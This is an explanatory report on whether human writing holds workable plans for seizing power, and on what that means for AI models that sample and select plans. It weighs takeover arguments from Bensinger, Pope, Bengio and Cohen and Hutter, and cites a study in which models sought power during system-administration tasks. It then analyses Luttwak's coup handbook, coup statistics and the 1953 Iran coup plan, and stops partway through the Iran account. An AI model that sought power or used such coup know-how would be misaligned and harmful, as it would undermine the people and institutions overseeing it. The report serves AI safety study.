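# Does human-written text contain workable plans for seizing power?

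## The dispute and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. That collection includes much of what people have written about taking power, such as histories of coups, memoirs, political thrillers, books on manipulation, and stories about machines that rule the world. Anyone can ask such a model for a plan to seize power, and someone with some money for computing can ask a thousand times and keep only the answer that looks best.

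Researchers who study the dangers of AI disagree over what that procedure might find. Some worry that human writing contains a usable plan for seizing power, and that a search through enough samples would uncover it. Others reply that people who write about seizures of power describe how events turned out but omit what a reader would need to repeat them, and that the most ambitious seizures in writing are all fictional. The dispute matters because several proposals for safe AI rely on the idea that a machine that imitates people will plan roughly as people do.

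In this report, a *power grab* is an attempt to take control of an organisation, a state or the world without the consent or legal process that should govern it.

### How a model comes to write a plan

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each pick is partly random, so the same request can produce a different text each time. A user can get a plan from a model that has learned only to predict text by writing the opening of a document that would naturally continue with a plan, such as a paragraph in which a capable person announces a goal and promises to explain how to reach it. The model then writes the explanation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes this as calling up a "persona". The training text comes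 from many sorts of people, and the opening words narrow down which sort the model will imitate.

The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a model trained on human text produces each possible plan, before anyone selects among them. The plans it rarely produces make up the *tail*. Both depend on the training text, which includes a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A plan from such a model may therefore draw on novels as much as on histories.

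Commercial language models have moved somewhat away from pure prediction. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others and penalize the model for straying far from its original, purely predictive version. They argue that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard, but it still ties these products to the base distribution, which is the subject of the dispute over human text.

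A plan has no effect until it is carried out. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, describes AI systems that now both write plans and carry them out. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out, revising it as results come back.

People draw many samples because it often works. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AlphaCode, which generated large numbers of candidate programs. These were filtered and grouped by how they behaved, and a handful were submitted. The survey also reports that in several fields where a computer can check the answers, the share of problems solved by at least one sample rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from ten samples to a hundred helps about as much as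 going from a hundred to a thousand.

The simplest form of the method is *best-of-n*. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes it as drawing n responses independently, scoring each and returning the highest-scoring one, with each further sample adding less than the last. The *judge* is whatever does the scoring, which can be a person, another model, or a practical test such as running a program to see whether it works.

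A large pool may well contain a good answer, but someone or something still has to recognise it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that early work kept to problems where the experimenters could score each output against a known right answer. Plans for seizing power have no known right answer, and for problems like that experimenters need a stand-in, usually a second model that has learned to predict what people would approve of. These stand-ins have flaws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that as n grows, the quality of the winning answer rises for a while and then falls, because a bigger pool holds more answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

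A *quantilizer* selects less greedily. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It ranks the plans in the base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best tenth, rather than always choosing the most extreme plan. This is meant to get better results than a typical person would while staying close to what people do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that a quantilizer will be less likely to seize resources if such conduct is "bizarre" by the standards of the base distribution. Whether human writing meets that condition depends on the writing, however carefully the selection step is designed.

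### Random plans and human plans

In April 2023, Rob Bensinger made the much-discussed claim, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, that executing a random plan for achieving a technological goal of superhuman ambition would very probably kill all humans. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) By a plan he meant a sequence of actions that pushes the world into some state that is hard to reach. The random plan is drawn, with a weighting by length, from all the plans that could be written in a formal language and would achieve the goal if executed. His example of such a goal was fast whole-brain emulation, the running of a working copy of a human brain on a computer.

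Bensinger gave three reasons. First, succeeding at something so hard usually takes knowledge and technology that would be enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, for nearly any goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats, a pattern called *instrumental convergence*. Third, humans are both a source of resources, through our bodies, food, water and air, and a threat, because we might build a rival machine with a different plan. He thought the danger came from the task and did not require malice in whoever made the plan. He allowed that some successful plans would be harmless, but thought the vast majority would not.

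An earlier dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth and gives a simpler version of the argument. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by likelihood of working. According to the dialogue, most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring them are unfriendly to human values. Someone who asks a question-answering machine for a hundred plans and expects half of them to be reasonable has underestimated how many possible plans there are.

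The random-draw argument has a weakness even before language models are considered. If the weighting favours short plans, as it seems to, a full plan for overpowering humanity may be less likely to be drawn than a shorter one that only completes the task. Dangerous steps may make a plan more likely to succeed, but they also make it longer, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The bigger gap is between a random plan and a plan from a machine that learned from people, and Bensinger tried to close it. He observed that nearly all the impressive plans we see come from humans, who share most of their values and habits of thought, so our sense of what a strong plan looks like comes from a narrow sample. He expected machine learning to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought training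 on human text would not change this, because a system can predict people well without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to be a cloud. He was unsure, though, whether systems like GPT could ever reach the level of ability he had in mind.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, had replied to a draft of the argument on Twitter, and Bensinger copied the reply beneath the finished post. Pope argued that if human plans do not look like random ones, as Bensinger had observed, that is evidence against the idea that layered search processes tend to produce random-looking plans. Presumably he meant that people are the product of such a process, since evolution searched over brains and brains search over actions. Pope also denied that training a neural network is anything like a random draw, and he complained that Bensinger had assumed a very pessimistic starting point without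 arguing for it.

In the thread that followed, a commenter asked Pope whether it wasn't enough that networks and people learn differently. Pope replied that a difference alone doesn't show danger, since people's brains also differ without making them all enemies, and that learning from human data gives a network some human leanings. He expected a full review of the evidence to favor his side slightly or moderately, and thought no extreme position was warranted. Another reader, who sided with the commenter, tried to repair Bensinger's argument by dropping the random draw and claiming only that human planning has many peculiarities that come from biology and culture. Large networks will lack these, the reader argued, so their plans will differ from ours more than any two people's plans differ from each other. The reader granted that Pope's two points had some weight, but put the burden of proof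 on anyone who concludes from them that things will probably be fine.

Pope seems to have the stronger argument about what a language model writes before anyone selects among its outputs. Developers train the base model to produce text that a person might have written, and sampling from human-like text is very different from sampling from all the plans that could be written. But that doesn't make the output safe, because people have planned coups, frauds and wars, and some of them wrote their plans down. If a model's plans resemble human plans, we next need to know what human plans contain.

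### The concern, the reply and what divides them

Bengio and colleagues come close to stating the concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that because humans are "not always benign and trustworthy", a model trained on their text should be expected to absorb malicious behaviour, including the pursuit of power, along with language and reasoning. They add that imitation doesn't limit a model to one person's level, because the model learns from almost every written source and can draw on more knowledge than any single author had. This worry is mainly about goals and conduct, though, which is a broader question than whether the text contains a ready-made plan. On selection, Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that keeping the best of many samples makes a model more powerful by favouring less likely and riskier outputs.

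Cohen and Hutter state the reply most clearly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They hold that human authors can describe the conquest of a fictional world but cannot write a plan that would conquer the real one. They are writing about the *imitation learner*, a system trained only to produce what a human would produce in the same situation.

Part of the trouble in weighing these views is that people on both sides slide between three separate questions.

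- Does the text exist? Has anybody written down, in a place from which a model could learn it, a plan that would work?
- Could a given actor carry it out? A plan that worked for a general with a tank regiment may be worthless to a student, or to a program with an email account.
- Would selection pick it? The plan has to come up among the samples, and the judge has to prefer it to everything else that came up.

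The concern holds only if the answer to each question is yes, and a yes to one settles little about the others. An archive might contain a good plan that only a government could use. A plan that anyone could use might be passed over for one that reads better but would fail. A model can also combine pieces it learned from many documents in one answer, so the base distribution might contain a workable plan even if no single document does. A reply to the concern therefore has to show that the pieces are missing or that they don't fit together.

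### Rare text, ambitious text and the size of the prize

Texts in the tail are rare, but they don't necessarily contain ambitious plans. A plan to take over a local club, written in Latin, would be extremely rare despite its modest aim, while stories of world conquest are common.

*SysAdmin* (2026) reports on tests in which models did system administration, the routine upkeep of computers, and another model judged whether they had sought power along the way. The rate was 1.82 percent across 2,800 completed tasks, so this behaviour came from the tail, and the power at stake was modest. When the experimenters deliberately steered the models toward such goals, the behaviour became easy to detect. How rare an output is depends on the request. A conquest that almost never appears when someone asks for help with a server will appear on the first try when someone asks for the plot of a thriller.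 Drawing more samples produces more of the outputs that the request made unlikely, which may be villainous or just oddly phrased.

We can measure a power grab's ambition separately, and roughly, by the size of its target: an organisation (such as a club, company or union), a state, or the world. The kind of evidence changes with the size of the target. People often take over organisations, and some of them explain how. Seizures of states are much less common, but historians have enough cases to compare. Nobody has taken over the world, so all accounts of it are fiction, forecasts or boasts.

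Both sides tend to argue from the scale that suits them. Cohen and Hutter's point about story-worlds is strongest against plans for ruling humanity and much weaker against plans for ousting a chairman. Bensinger's random draw concerns goals beyond any human's reach, and it implies nothing about a plan to win control of a parish council. A commenter under the dialogue about curing cancer raised this difficulty by substituting other goals, such as beating a chess grandmaster, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the USA and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, yet the commenter thought it clearly fails for chess and was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Something other than its form must determine where it starts to hold, and nobody in the discussion could say exactly where that was.

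### Four tests for a plan

A *described plan* is an author's account of what somebody did or would do and how it ended. An *executable plan* is a text that a given actor could follow, here and now, with a real chance of success. Four tests help determine whether a described plan is also executable.

An invented case shows how they work. A man writes a blog post about the year he took over the committee of his sailing club. He had eleven friends join in the month before the annual meeting, and an ally who handled the club's post deliberately didn't send the notice to most of the older members. At the meeting, the twelve of them outvoted the nine other people who came, and took every office and control of the cheque book. A woman in another town reads the post. She wants to do the same to her gardening society, and she has a dozen loyal friends and an ally who sends out the society's post.

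A text passes the test of *detail* if it gives steps that someone can act on. The blog post does fairly well. It says when to join, how many votes were enough and which notices went astray. It leaves out how the man sounded out his friends without others finding out, which he may never have thought of as a skill. Such know-how, which people gain by practice and written accounts omit, is called *tacit knowledge*. In a small club she can probably manage without it, so the post passes.

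*Means* covers people, money, position and access. She has the friends, they can afford the subscription, and the ally gives her access to the mailing list. That is a pass too, but it would be a fail for a newcomer with the same blog post and no friends, so it makes no sense to call a text executable without saying for whom.

Her problem is *fit*, the requirement that a plan suit the present target. Her society gives a vote only to people who have been members for six months. The sailing club had no such rule, so the man had no reason to mention one. If she followed his plan exactly, she would gain twelve new members who couldn't yet vote.

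*Response* is a plan's ability to survive errors and opponents. Suppose the treasurer of the gardening society notices a dozen applications in one week, rings the older members and has the meeting postponed. The blog post doesn't explain what to do next. Nobody noticed in the man's case, so he describes his success without showing what he would have done if somebody had.

She could fix the plan by reading the rule book, having her friends join half a year earlier, spacing out the applications, and thinking about the treasurer in advance. But then much of what makes the plan work would come from her, not from the blog. Similarly, if a model carries out a plan step by step and revises it after each result, as Tarsney describes, a text with little detail might be enough to start with, and the danger would come more from the model's skill at revising than from anything it took from human writing.

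A judge who scores plans by reading them can check the detail, compare the means with what the actor has, and check the fit if the rule book is available. To assess the response, though, the judge has to guess what the treasurer will do.

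## A published coup handbook and the record of attempted coups

The best candidate for an executable plan in print is *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (Luttwak, 2016), a revision of a book first published in 1968. The book has gone through seven editions in English and nineteen in other languages. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who later worked as a contractor for the US Department of Defense, first published it as a very young man. In the original preface, he compared it to a cookery book and said that any lay person with enthusiasm and "the right ingredients" could use it to carry out a coup.

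It's hard to know how seriously he meant this. The same preface includes a joke about the democratization of the coup, and in 2016 he wrote that he had never meant to write a real do-it-yourself manual. He had wanted to explain politics in the newly independent states of the 1960s, which he thought Western intellectuals badly misunderstood, but his intentions don't determine whether his instructions work.

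### What Luttwak covers and what he leaves out

Luttwak defines a coup as plotters infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to take control of the rest. The plotters have neither the crowds that carry out much of a revolution nor, at the start, the troops that fight a civil war. They rely on a modern state running somewhat like a machine, in that officials and soldiers carry out an order if it reaches them from the right level in the usual form.

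The book has chapters on what a coup is, when one is possible, and its strategy, planning and execution, with appendices on repression, tactics and statistics. Kirkus Reviews' 1969 review, *Coup d'Etat*, called it a technical manual, but noted that Luttwak sets no rigid rules and repeatedly points to circumstances that call for variation.

One of Luttwak's three conditions for a target state is that only a small part of the population takes part in politics, by which he means having a general understanding of how political life works. He argues that where most people are poor and cut off from the government, they see a coup as one distant set of rulers replacing another. Junior officials obey whoever pays their salaries, and most senior ones find it safer to do nothing, which is enough for the plotters. He thinks plotters could carry out a coup in Britain but could not hold power for long,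 because the public and the civil service would act to restore a legitimate leadership.

The state must also be largely independent of foreign powers. Hungarian revolutionaries in 1956 quickly won control of the army, the police and the radio, but still lost because the old government's power had come from Soviet troops. The generals who overthrew President Diem of South Vietnam in 1963 understood this and sounded out the American embassy first.

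Luttwak's remaining condition, which he calls organic unity, is that whoever holds the political centre must really control the country. In the Congo of the early 1960s, most provinces ran their own affairs, so a coup in the capital would have won only a small fraction of the territory. He suggests that plotters who seized Washington would have gained very little in 1800 and a good deal more by 1900.

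Luttwak allows that a deep economic crisis, a lost war or years of unstable government can weaken even a rich country enough to make it a target. His example is France in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle returned to power by formally legal means that Luttwak considers analogous to a coup.

A reader could check most of this in a good library. The details Luttwak leaves blank are harder to find. Several of his tables concern an imaginary "Country X", and one deals with the recruitment prospects in a single battalion. To use them, a plotter would have to replace the imaginary officers with real ones and judge correctly whom each would obey or betray. Nobody publishes that information, and a plotter who asks around for it may be arrested.

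The handbook is also dated. Luttwak concedes in the 2016 preface that seizing the radio station achieves little in a country with a dozen broadcasters and social media. More importantly, many rulers now protect themselves by keeping several separate armed forces, discouraging them from talking to each other, and having rival agencies spy on all of them. South Korea removed one such division in 1977 when, under American pressure to coordinate better against the North, it merged three military security agencies into one. Two years later, after the president's assassination, the general in charge of the merged agency used it to take power.

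Security officials from more than one country have told Luttwak that his book helped to prompt these precautions. His publisher quotes Charles Glass, writing in the *Times Literary Supplement*, as finding as much wisdom in it on the counter-coup as on the coup. Unlike the woman with the gardening society, who could hope that her treasurer hadn't read the blog post, a plotter using a famous handbook has to assume that the government has read it too.

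### The people who owned a manual

People have told Luttwak that his book guided various coups, and he says its use in two successive coups in the Philippines is documented. The earliest use he thinks is backed by firm evidence was in Morocco, and it ended in disaster.

On August 16, 1972, four Moroccan air force jets fired on the airliner that was bringing King Hassan II home from France. They were reportedly acting on the orders of General Mohamed Oufkir, the minister of defence and the most powerful man in Morocco after the king. The pilots shot badly and the airliner landed at Rabat, where air force jets attacked it again, killing eight people and injuring forty. The king survived. Loyal troops arrested hundreds of people at the rebels' air base, and Oufkir died of multiple gunshot wounds the same day. According to Luttwak, people who searched the general's study found a heavily annotated,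 blood-spattered copy of the handbook's French edition on his desk.

There is little doubt about the attack. Executed Today's *1972* gives much the same account, and adds a story that the king took over the radio himself and pretended to be a flight engineer. The evidence for the book on the desk is much weaker. Luttwak names no source for the search, and an author has an obvious interest in such a story, although he remarks that a total failure is a poor advertisement. The blood on the book is also hard to explain if Oufkir died where the official version says he did. In that version, which Executed Today reports, he was confronted at the royal palace in Skhirat that night and killed himself, but the book was in his study. The official version may be false, since multiple gunshot wounds are unusual in a suicide, or somebody may have embellished the story of the book.

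Even if the copy was real, notes in its margins would show only that Oufkir read Luttwak, not that he followed him. Shooting at the king's plane doesn't look much like the quiet infiltration Luttwak describes, and Luttwak warns that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. So the failure hardly counts against his advice. It does show that a plotter with very good means can still fail. Oufkir had a position that almost no reader of the book could hope for, and he lost because of poor marksmanship and possibly the king's quick thinking.

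Ken Connor, a long-serving member of Britain's special forces, and the writer David Hebditch later wrote their own manual, *How to Stage a Military Coup*. Gookins (2020), a US Army major, reviewed the 2017 edition in a piece also titled *How to Stage A Military Coup*. He admired their knowledge of past coups but found their advice so broad that a reader wants to answer "of course you need to do that". One lesson, in his summary, is that great powers consider their own political goals when deciding whether to support a coup. Connor and Hebditch also mixed an invented plot against the British government into the history, and Gookins could not tell where the fiction stopped. He concluded that the book offers no true framework for carrying out a coup.

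If a professionally trained officer couldn't separate the invented plot from the real history, a language model that draws on such a book could easily include part of the fiction in a plan.

Hebditch mentions in the foreword that the FBI seized a copy of the book when it raided a group of coup planners in north Georgia. So each manual has turned up among the belongings of plotters who failed. This doesn't show that the manuals are useless, because a plotter who wins controls the investigators, and nobody searches his home or records what he owned.

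Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested one piece of advice common in coup handbooks against coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Plotters who managed to follow it succeeded more often. The advice therefore seems to have some value, although plotters whose coup is already going well probably find it easier to follow. Matthews also found that rulers can make the advice harder to follow by creating a special guard unit in advance.

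### Why other officers go along

Even a plotter with a good manual and a suitable country needs other officers to join in, or at least to stay in their barracks. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain when they do. He studied coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes two older views of coups that Singh rejected. Some writers, most notably Luttwak, treat a coup as a battle that the more skilful side will probably win. Singh replied that both sides want to rule the country, not ruin it, so they avoid using their full force, and the losers generally flee or surrender. Other writers treat a coup as a kind of violent election among officers, but most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed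 said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

Singh instead argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, which he defines, in a passage quoted by Good Authority, as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Suppose a colonel who commands a battalion near the capital hears at dawn that a coup has begun. He may lose his career or his life if he resists and the plotters win, or if he joins them and they lose. If the army splits evenly, his soldiers may have to fight a civil war. His opinion of the plotters therefore matters less to him than his guess about what the other commanders will do, and they are in the same position, trying to guess what he will do.

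Commanders have no time to find out which side the others will back, so they look for signs. The plotters have to convince everyone that the army has already come over to them, which Singh calls "making a fact". If enough commanders believe the claim, they fall into line and it becomes true, even if it was false when the plotters made it. The government can use the same tactic. According to Singh, the plotters in the failed Soviet coup of 1991 had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side spread the word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

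Singh sorted coup attempts into those led from the top of the army (usually by generals), the middle (majors to colonels) and the bottom (captains and below, including ordinary soldiers). Orbach reports that Singh found the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders. Singh's theory helps explain why. Other officers can easily believe a general who announces that the army is behind him, but they may wonder whether the generals support a captain who says the same.

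In *Seizing Power*, a mostly admiring review, Sutton (2016) objects that higher-ranking officers may simply have more troops and weapons. Credibility and firepower are hard to separate as explanations because promotion brings both.

A second dataset shows the same pattern. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) classifies 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by the leaders' place in politics. Officers who belonged to the ruling elite were much more likely to succeed than officers outside it. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt appears in both groups. In 1952 he led a coup as a colonel outside the elite. By 1954 he was still a colonel but had a seat on the ruling military council, which gave him power that no book could have. The paper therefore counts the coup he led that year as one from the top.

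Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it leaves out what officers find believable. In February 1936, a group of Japanese junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join until the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Because his officers regarded him as divine, none of them could then expect the others to side with the rebels. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators kept assuring other officers that the whole army supported them, but this was no longer convincing once people knew that Hitler was alive.

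Turkey's failed coup of 2016 gives the most reason to doubt that plotters could rely on a text. The rebels occupied a major television station and announced that they had won, as Orbach thinks Singh would have advised. But the president reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh had concluded that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. Luttwak's condition about political participation fits the outcome better, because Turkey has a large population used to elections and party politics.

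### Counting the attempts

The political scientists Powell and Thyne maintain the best-known list of coups. They count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. Up to 2017, the list had 475 attempts, of which 235 succeeded. By the end of 2023, it had 491 attempts and 245 successes, a rate of 49.9 percent. Noon Post gives a slightly later total of 492 attempts, including 220 in Africa, of which 109 succeeded.

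The count of attempted coups is still changing. Soldiers in Benin announced a takeover on state television on December 7, 2025, and the government was back in control a day later. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that larger revisions were coming.

Other lists give similar success rates. Singh's data have 471 attempts and 238 successes, and Albrecht and colleagues count 229 successes among their 477. The lowest rate among the lists they compare is about 40 percent, from data by Marshall and Marshall. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026, along with 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent if they count as failures.

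### Why the success rate doesn't carry over

About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, which is surprisingly high for such a dangerous crime. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects the odds they insist on before they act and reveals little about how hard the government is to overthrow. This is a reason to doubt that someone who followed a detailed account of a past coup, whether they found it or got it from a language model, would have an even chance of success.

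Let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the value that plotters put on winning and *C* how bad losing would be for them, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). Plotters who fear failure as much as they want power therefore need a chance better than one half, and those who fear it three times as much need one better than three quarters. If each group acts as soon as its chance passes the threshold, most attempts will have a chance of success just above the threshold, and the recorded success rate will be close to it.

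In a hypothetical case, a thousand groups of officers have the same written plan. A hundred of them are well placed, with friends in the right commands and a ruler few people want to defend, and their chance of success is 50 percent. The other nine hundred have a 5 percent chance. Each group knows its own chance and acts only if it is at least 50 percent. The hundred well-placed groups act and fifty succeed, so historians record a success rate of 50 percent. But a reader who follows the plan from a bad position has only a 5 percent chance. If all thousand groups had acted, 95 would have succeeded, or 9.5 percent.

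Suppose the government improves its defences so that only twenty groups are well placed, and there are now twenty attempts and ten successes. Attempts have fallen by four fifths and the success rate hasn't changed, which is the pattern Capozza sees in the real record. A reader who takes the plan from an archive and acts on it from a randomly chosen one of the thousand positions has just under a 6 percent chance of success.

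Real plotters sometimes back out. Orbach describes a society of mid-ranking Japanese officers that planned two coups around 1930. Its plans included a massacre of the country's political leaders. It gave up both times when senior generals withdrew their support or seemed about to resist. A list of overt attempts leaves out plots that stop at this stage, so the record contains few cases from which a reader could learn when not to act. The Cline Center's data also includes conspiracies, but only those that somebody discovered.

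Capozza's claim is probably too strong if it means that plotters everywhere judge their chances well and wait for the same odds. On Powell and Thyne's list up to 2023, none of the thirteen attempts in Venezuela succeeded, compared with eight of twelve in Syria. If each Venezuelan attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of all thirteen failing would be about one in eight thousand. Venezuela is an extreme case picked from a long list of countries, so this figure overstates the evidence against Capozza's claim, but it still suggests that many plotters there were overconfident or had reasons to act on poor odds, such as expecting imminent arrest.

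The success rate may not have been steady, either. Capozza holds that it has barely changed, but GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* (2022) reports that coups have become both less common and less successful in recent decades. The latest wave runs against that decline, with Noon Post counting at least ten successes and seven failures since 2020.

The argument about copying can hold despite these objections. It only requires that plotters judge their chances somewhat better than random guessing would, and that they hold back at least some of the time when those chances look bad. If they do, the attempts in the record had better prospects than the same plan would have if someone simply copied it.

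Capozza's account is also relevant to the dispute about rank, because he holds that a group's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate. If he is right, senior officers' success probably has less to do with their weapons than Sutton suspected. In Capozza's model, adding people who hold no important position contributes nothing, so more followers can't make up for a lack of generals.

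Coup plotters do seem to copy one another. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* suggests that African plotters have been noting each other's successes. Senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed their president a week before the failed coup in Benin, which lasted a day even though its plotters had a recent example to follow.

### The handbook under the four tests

Luttwak's account is fairly detailed. It follows a coup from its preconditions through to its execution, which is more than most histories attempt. But he can't put on paper how to judge particular people or the right moment. That knowledge is tacit, and if Singh and Capozza are right, it has a large effect on whether a coup succeeds.

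Nearly everyone who could buy the book lacks the means to carry out its plan, because they have no officers to call on. An AI system lacks the means too, unless other AI systems could take the place of human accomplices. A defence minister has them, as Oufkir did.

Luttwak helps readers judge whether his plan fits their situation better than the sailing-club blogger does, because he tells them how to recognise a country where his methods won't work. Readers still have to check this themselves, and a check that was sound in 1968 may mislead them now.

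Luttwak's handbook is weakest on how defenders will respond. They have had decades to study it, and no general text can predict what a particular king will say over the radio. A skilled plotter could adapt as events unfold, but he would then be relying more on his own skill than on the handbook.

The handbook might therefore come close to being executable only for senior officers in fragile states who already have allies in the right places. It may improve their chances, though nobody seems to have measured by how much, and they need it least. Cohen and Hutter's point about fictional conquests is less useful at this scale, because Luttwak wrote about real states, and plotters have taken over real states more than two hundred times since 1950. Most of his readers lack the necessary position and accomplices, which a text can't supply however realistic it is. A plan should do better on means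 and fit if planners write it for one country at one moment, with agents and money already in place, as they did for the 1953 coup in Iran.

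## The written plan for the 1953 coup in Iran

In 1953, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) worked together to overthrow Mohammad Mossadeq, the prime minister of Iran, in an operation codenamed TPAJAX. Mossadeq fell on August 19, and Fazlollah Zahedi, a former general, replaced him. In *The 1953 Coup D'Etat in Iran* (1987), the political scientist Mark Gasiorowski calls the operation the first in which the United States used covert action in peacetime to overthrow a foreign government.

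Two men working for the CIA and Britain's SIS wrote a plan for the coup eleven weeks before it happened, and anyone can now read it online. They told their superiors what to do next, and the government they wanted to remove did fall. The plan is the strongest evidence against the view that writing about power grabs only reports how they turned out.

The quarrel began in 1951, when Mossadeq nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which was half owned by the British government. *Zendebad Shah* (Koch, 1998), a history written inside the CIA, describes how Britain went to the International Court of Justice, imposed an embargo, held naval exercises and considered removing Mossadeq covertly. The British had no American partner for covert action until Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. American officials mainly feared that Iran would join the Soviet bloc, and they worried about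 the Tudeh, Iran's communist party.

### From Nicosia to the web

Most of what we know about the drafting comes from *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran*, a secret history by Donald Wilber, a CIA consultant and one of the drafters. He wrote it in March 1954, and the agency issued it internally in 1969. Wilber and Norman Darbyshire, the Persian-speaking head of SIS's Iran branch, worked on the plan in Nicosia, Cyprus, from May 13 to May 30, 1953. SIS's files there were so poor that the two men had to ask Tehran and Washington about individual army officers.

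The CIA's *Summary of an Operational Plan* (1953) is eight pages long and starts with payments of $35,000 and $25,000 to Zahedi. Envoys would then press the young Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, to back Zahedi, and warn him that his dynasty would fall if he refused. On the day of the coup, demonstrators would take religious refuge in the grounds of parliament, and deputies, some of them bribed, would censure Mossadeq. Wilber and Darbyshire called this route "quasi-legal" and expected it to take until early afternoon. If it failed, a military coup would follow that evening.

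CIA officers went through the draft in Beirut in June. The draft had implied action against Mossadeq's strongest supporters, such as the leaders of the Qashqai tribe, but the officers decided to concentrate on building up his opponents instead. The CIA's station chief in Tehran asked for an alternative plan, which his station kept in reserve until the end. The text took its final form in London, where SIS staff paid attention mainly to the wording. The British prime minister approved the plan on July 1 and Eisenhower on July 11.

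The CIA tried hard to keep these papers secret. When the National Security Archive, a research group, sued for two of the agency's histories of the coup, the CIA released one sentence out of 339 pages (Byrne, 2000). After a former official leaked Wilber's history, *The New York Times* posted the history's summary and the planning papers online in April 2000, and the main text in June. In 2017, the CIA released a censored version of Koch's history, and the State Department published *Planning and Implementation of Operation TPAJAX, March–August 1953*, which includes cables transcribed from microfilm that no longer exists. The government declassified the Nicosia summary, with some names blacked out, on January 2, 2025, almost 25 years after the newspaper posted it.

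So the text exists, and language models have very probably trained on it.

### The first attempt

According to Wilber, the plan assumed that Zahedi was the only candidate with enough vigour and courage, that the Shah would be very reluctant to act but the agencies could force him to, and that the armed forces would follow the Shah if they had to choose clearly between him and Mossadeq. Some Americans had doubts. The Tehran station doubted that the Shah would act decisively, headquarters wondered about supporting somebody other than Zahedi, and the ambassador at first thought it a mistake to count on the Shah.

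The planners were right about the Shah's reluctance. His twin sister flew in to persuade him, followed by Norman Schwarzkopf, an American general he had known for years. The Shah feared hidden microphones, so he took Schwarzkopf into a ballroom, pulled a table to the middle of the floor and sat on it with him to talk. He still refused to sign anything. Kermit Roosevelt, who led the operation in Tehran, and Asadollah Rashidian, SIS's principal agent, pressed him for almost two more weeks. Luckily for them, Eisenhower departed from the script of a speech on August 4 and implied that he would not let Iran fall to communism. Roosevelt told the Shah that the remark was meant for him. By the night of August 13, the Shah had signed two decrees, one dismissing Mossadeq and the other appointing Zahedi.

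By then Mossadeq had made the parliamentary part of the plan unworkable. He had told the deputies who supported him to resign, and then held a referendum on dissolving parliament, which Wilber calls an obvious fake. The referendum gave the plotters good material for propaganda, but it left them without a working parliament to censure him, so they had to rely on the decrees.

The military planning was much weaker. According to a report that Wilber attached to his history, the CIA began with almost no contacts in the Iranian army who could help, and the Pentagon had no tactical map of Tehran. Zahedi could not count on any of the capital's five brigades. The first military plan depended on a single brigade, and SIS had wrongly vouched for its commander. The report describes the military talks in Cyprus as extremely disappointing because they showed how few resources the two agencies had for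 such a large aim. The CIA's military planner, George Carroll, worked at night with a few Iranian colonels and only in August put together a plan based on forty officers who commanded troops in the city.

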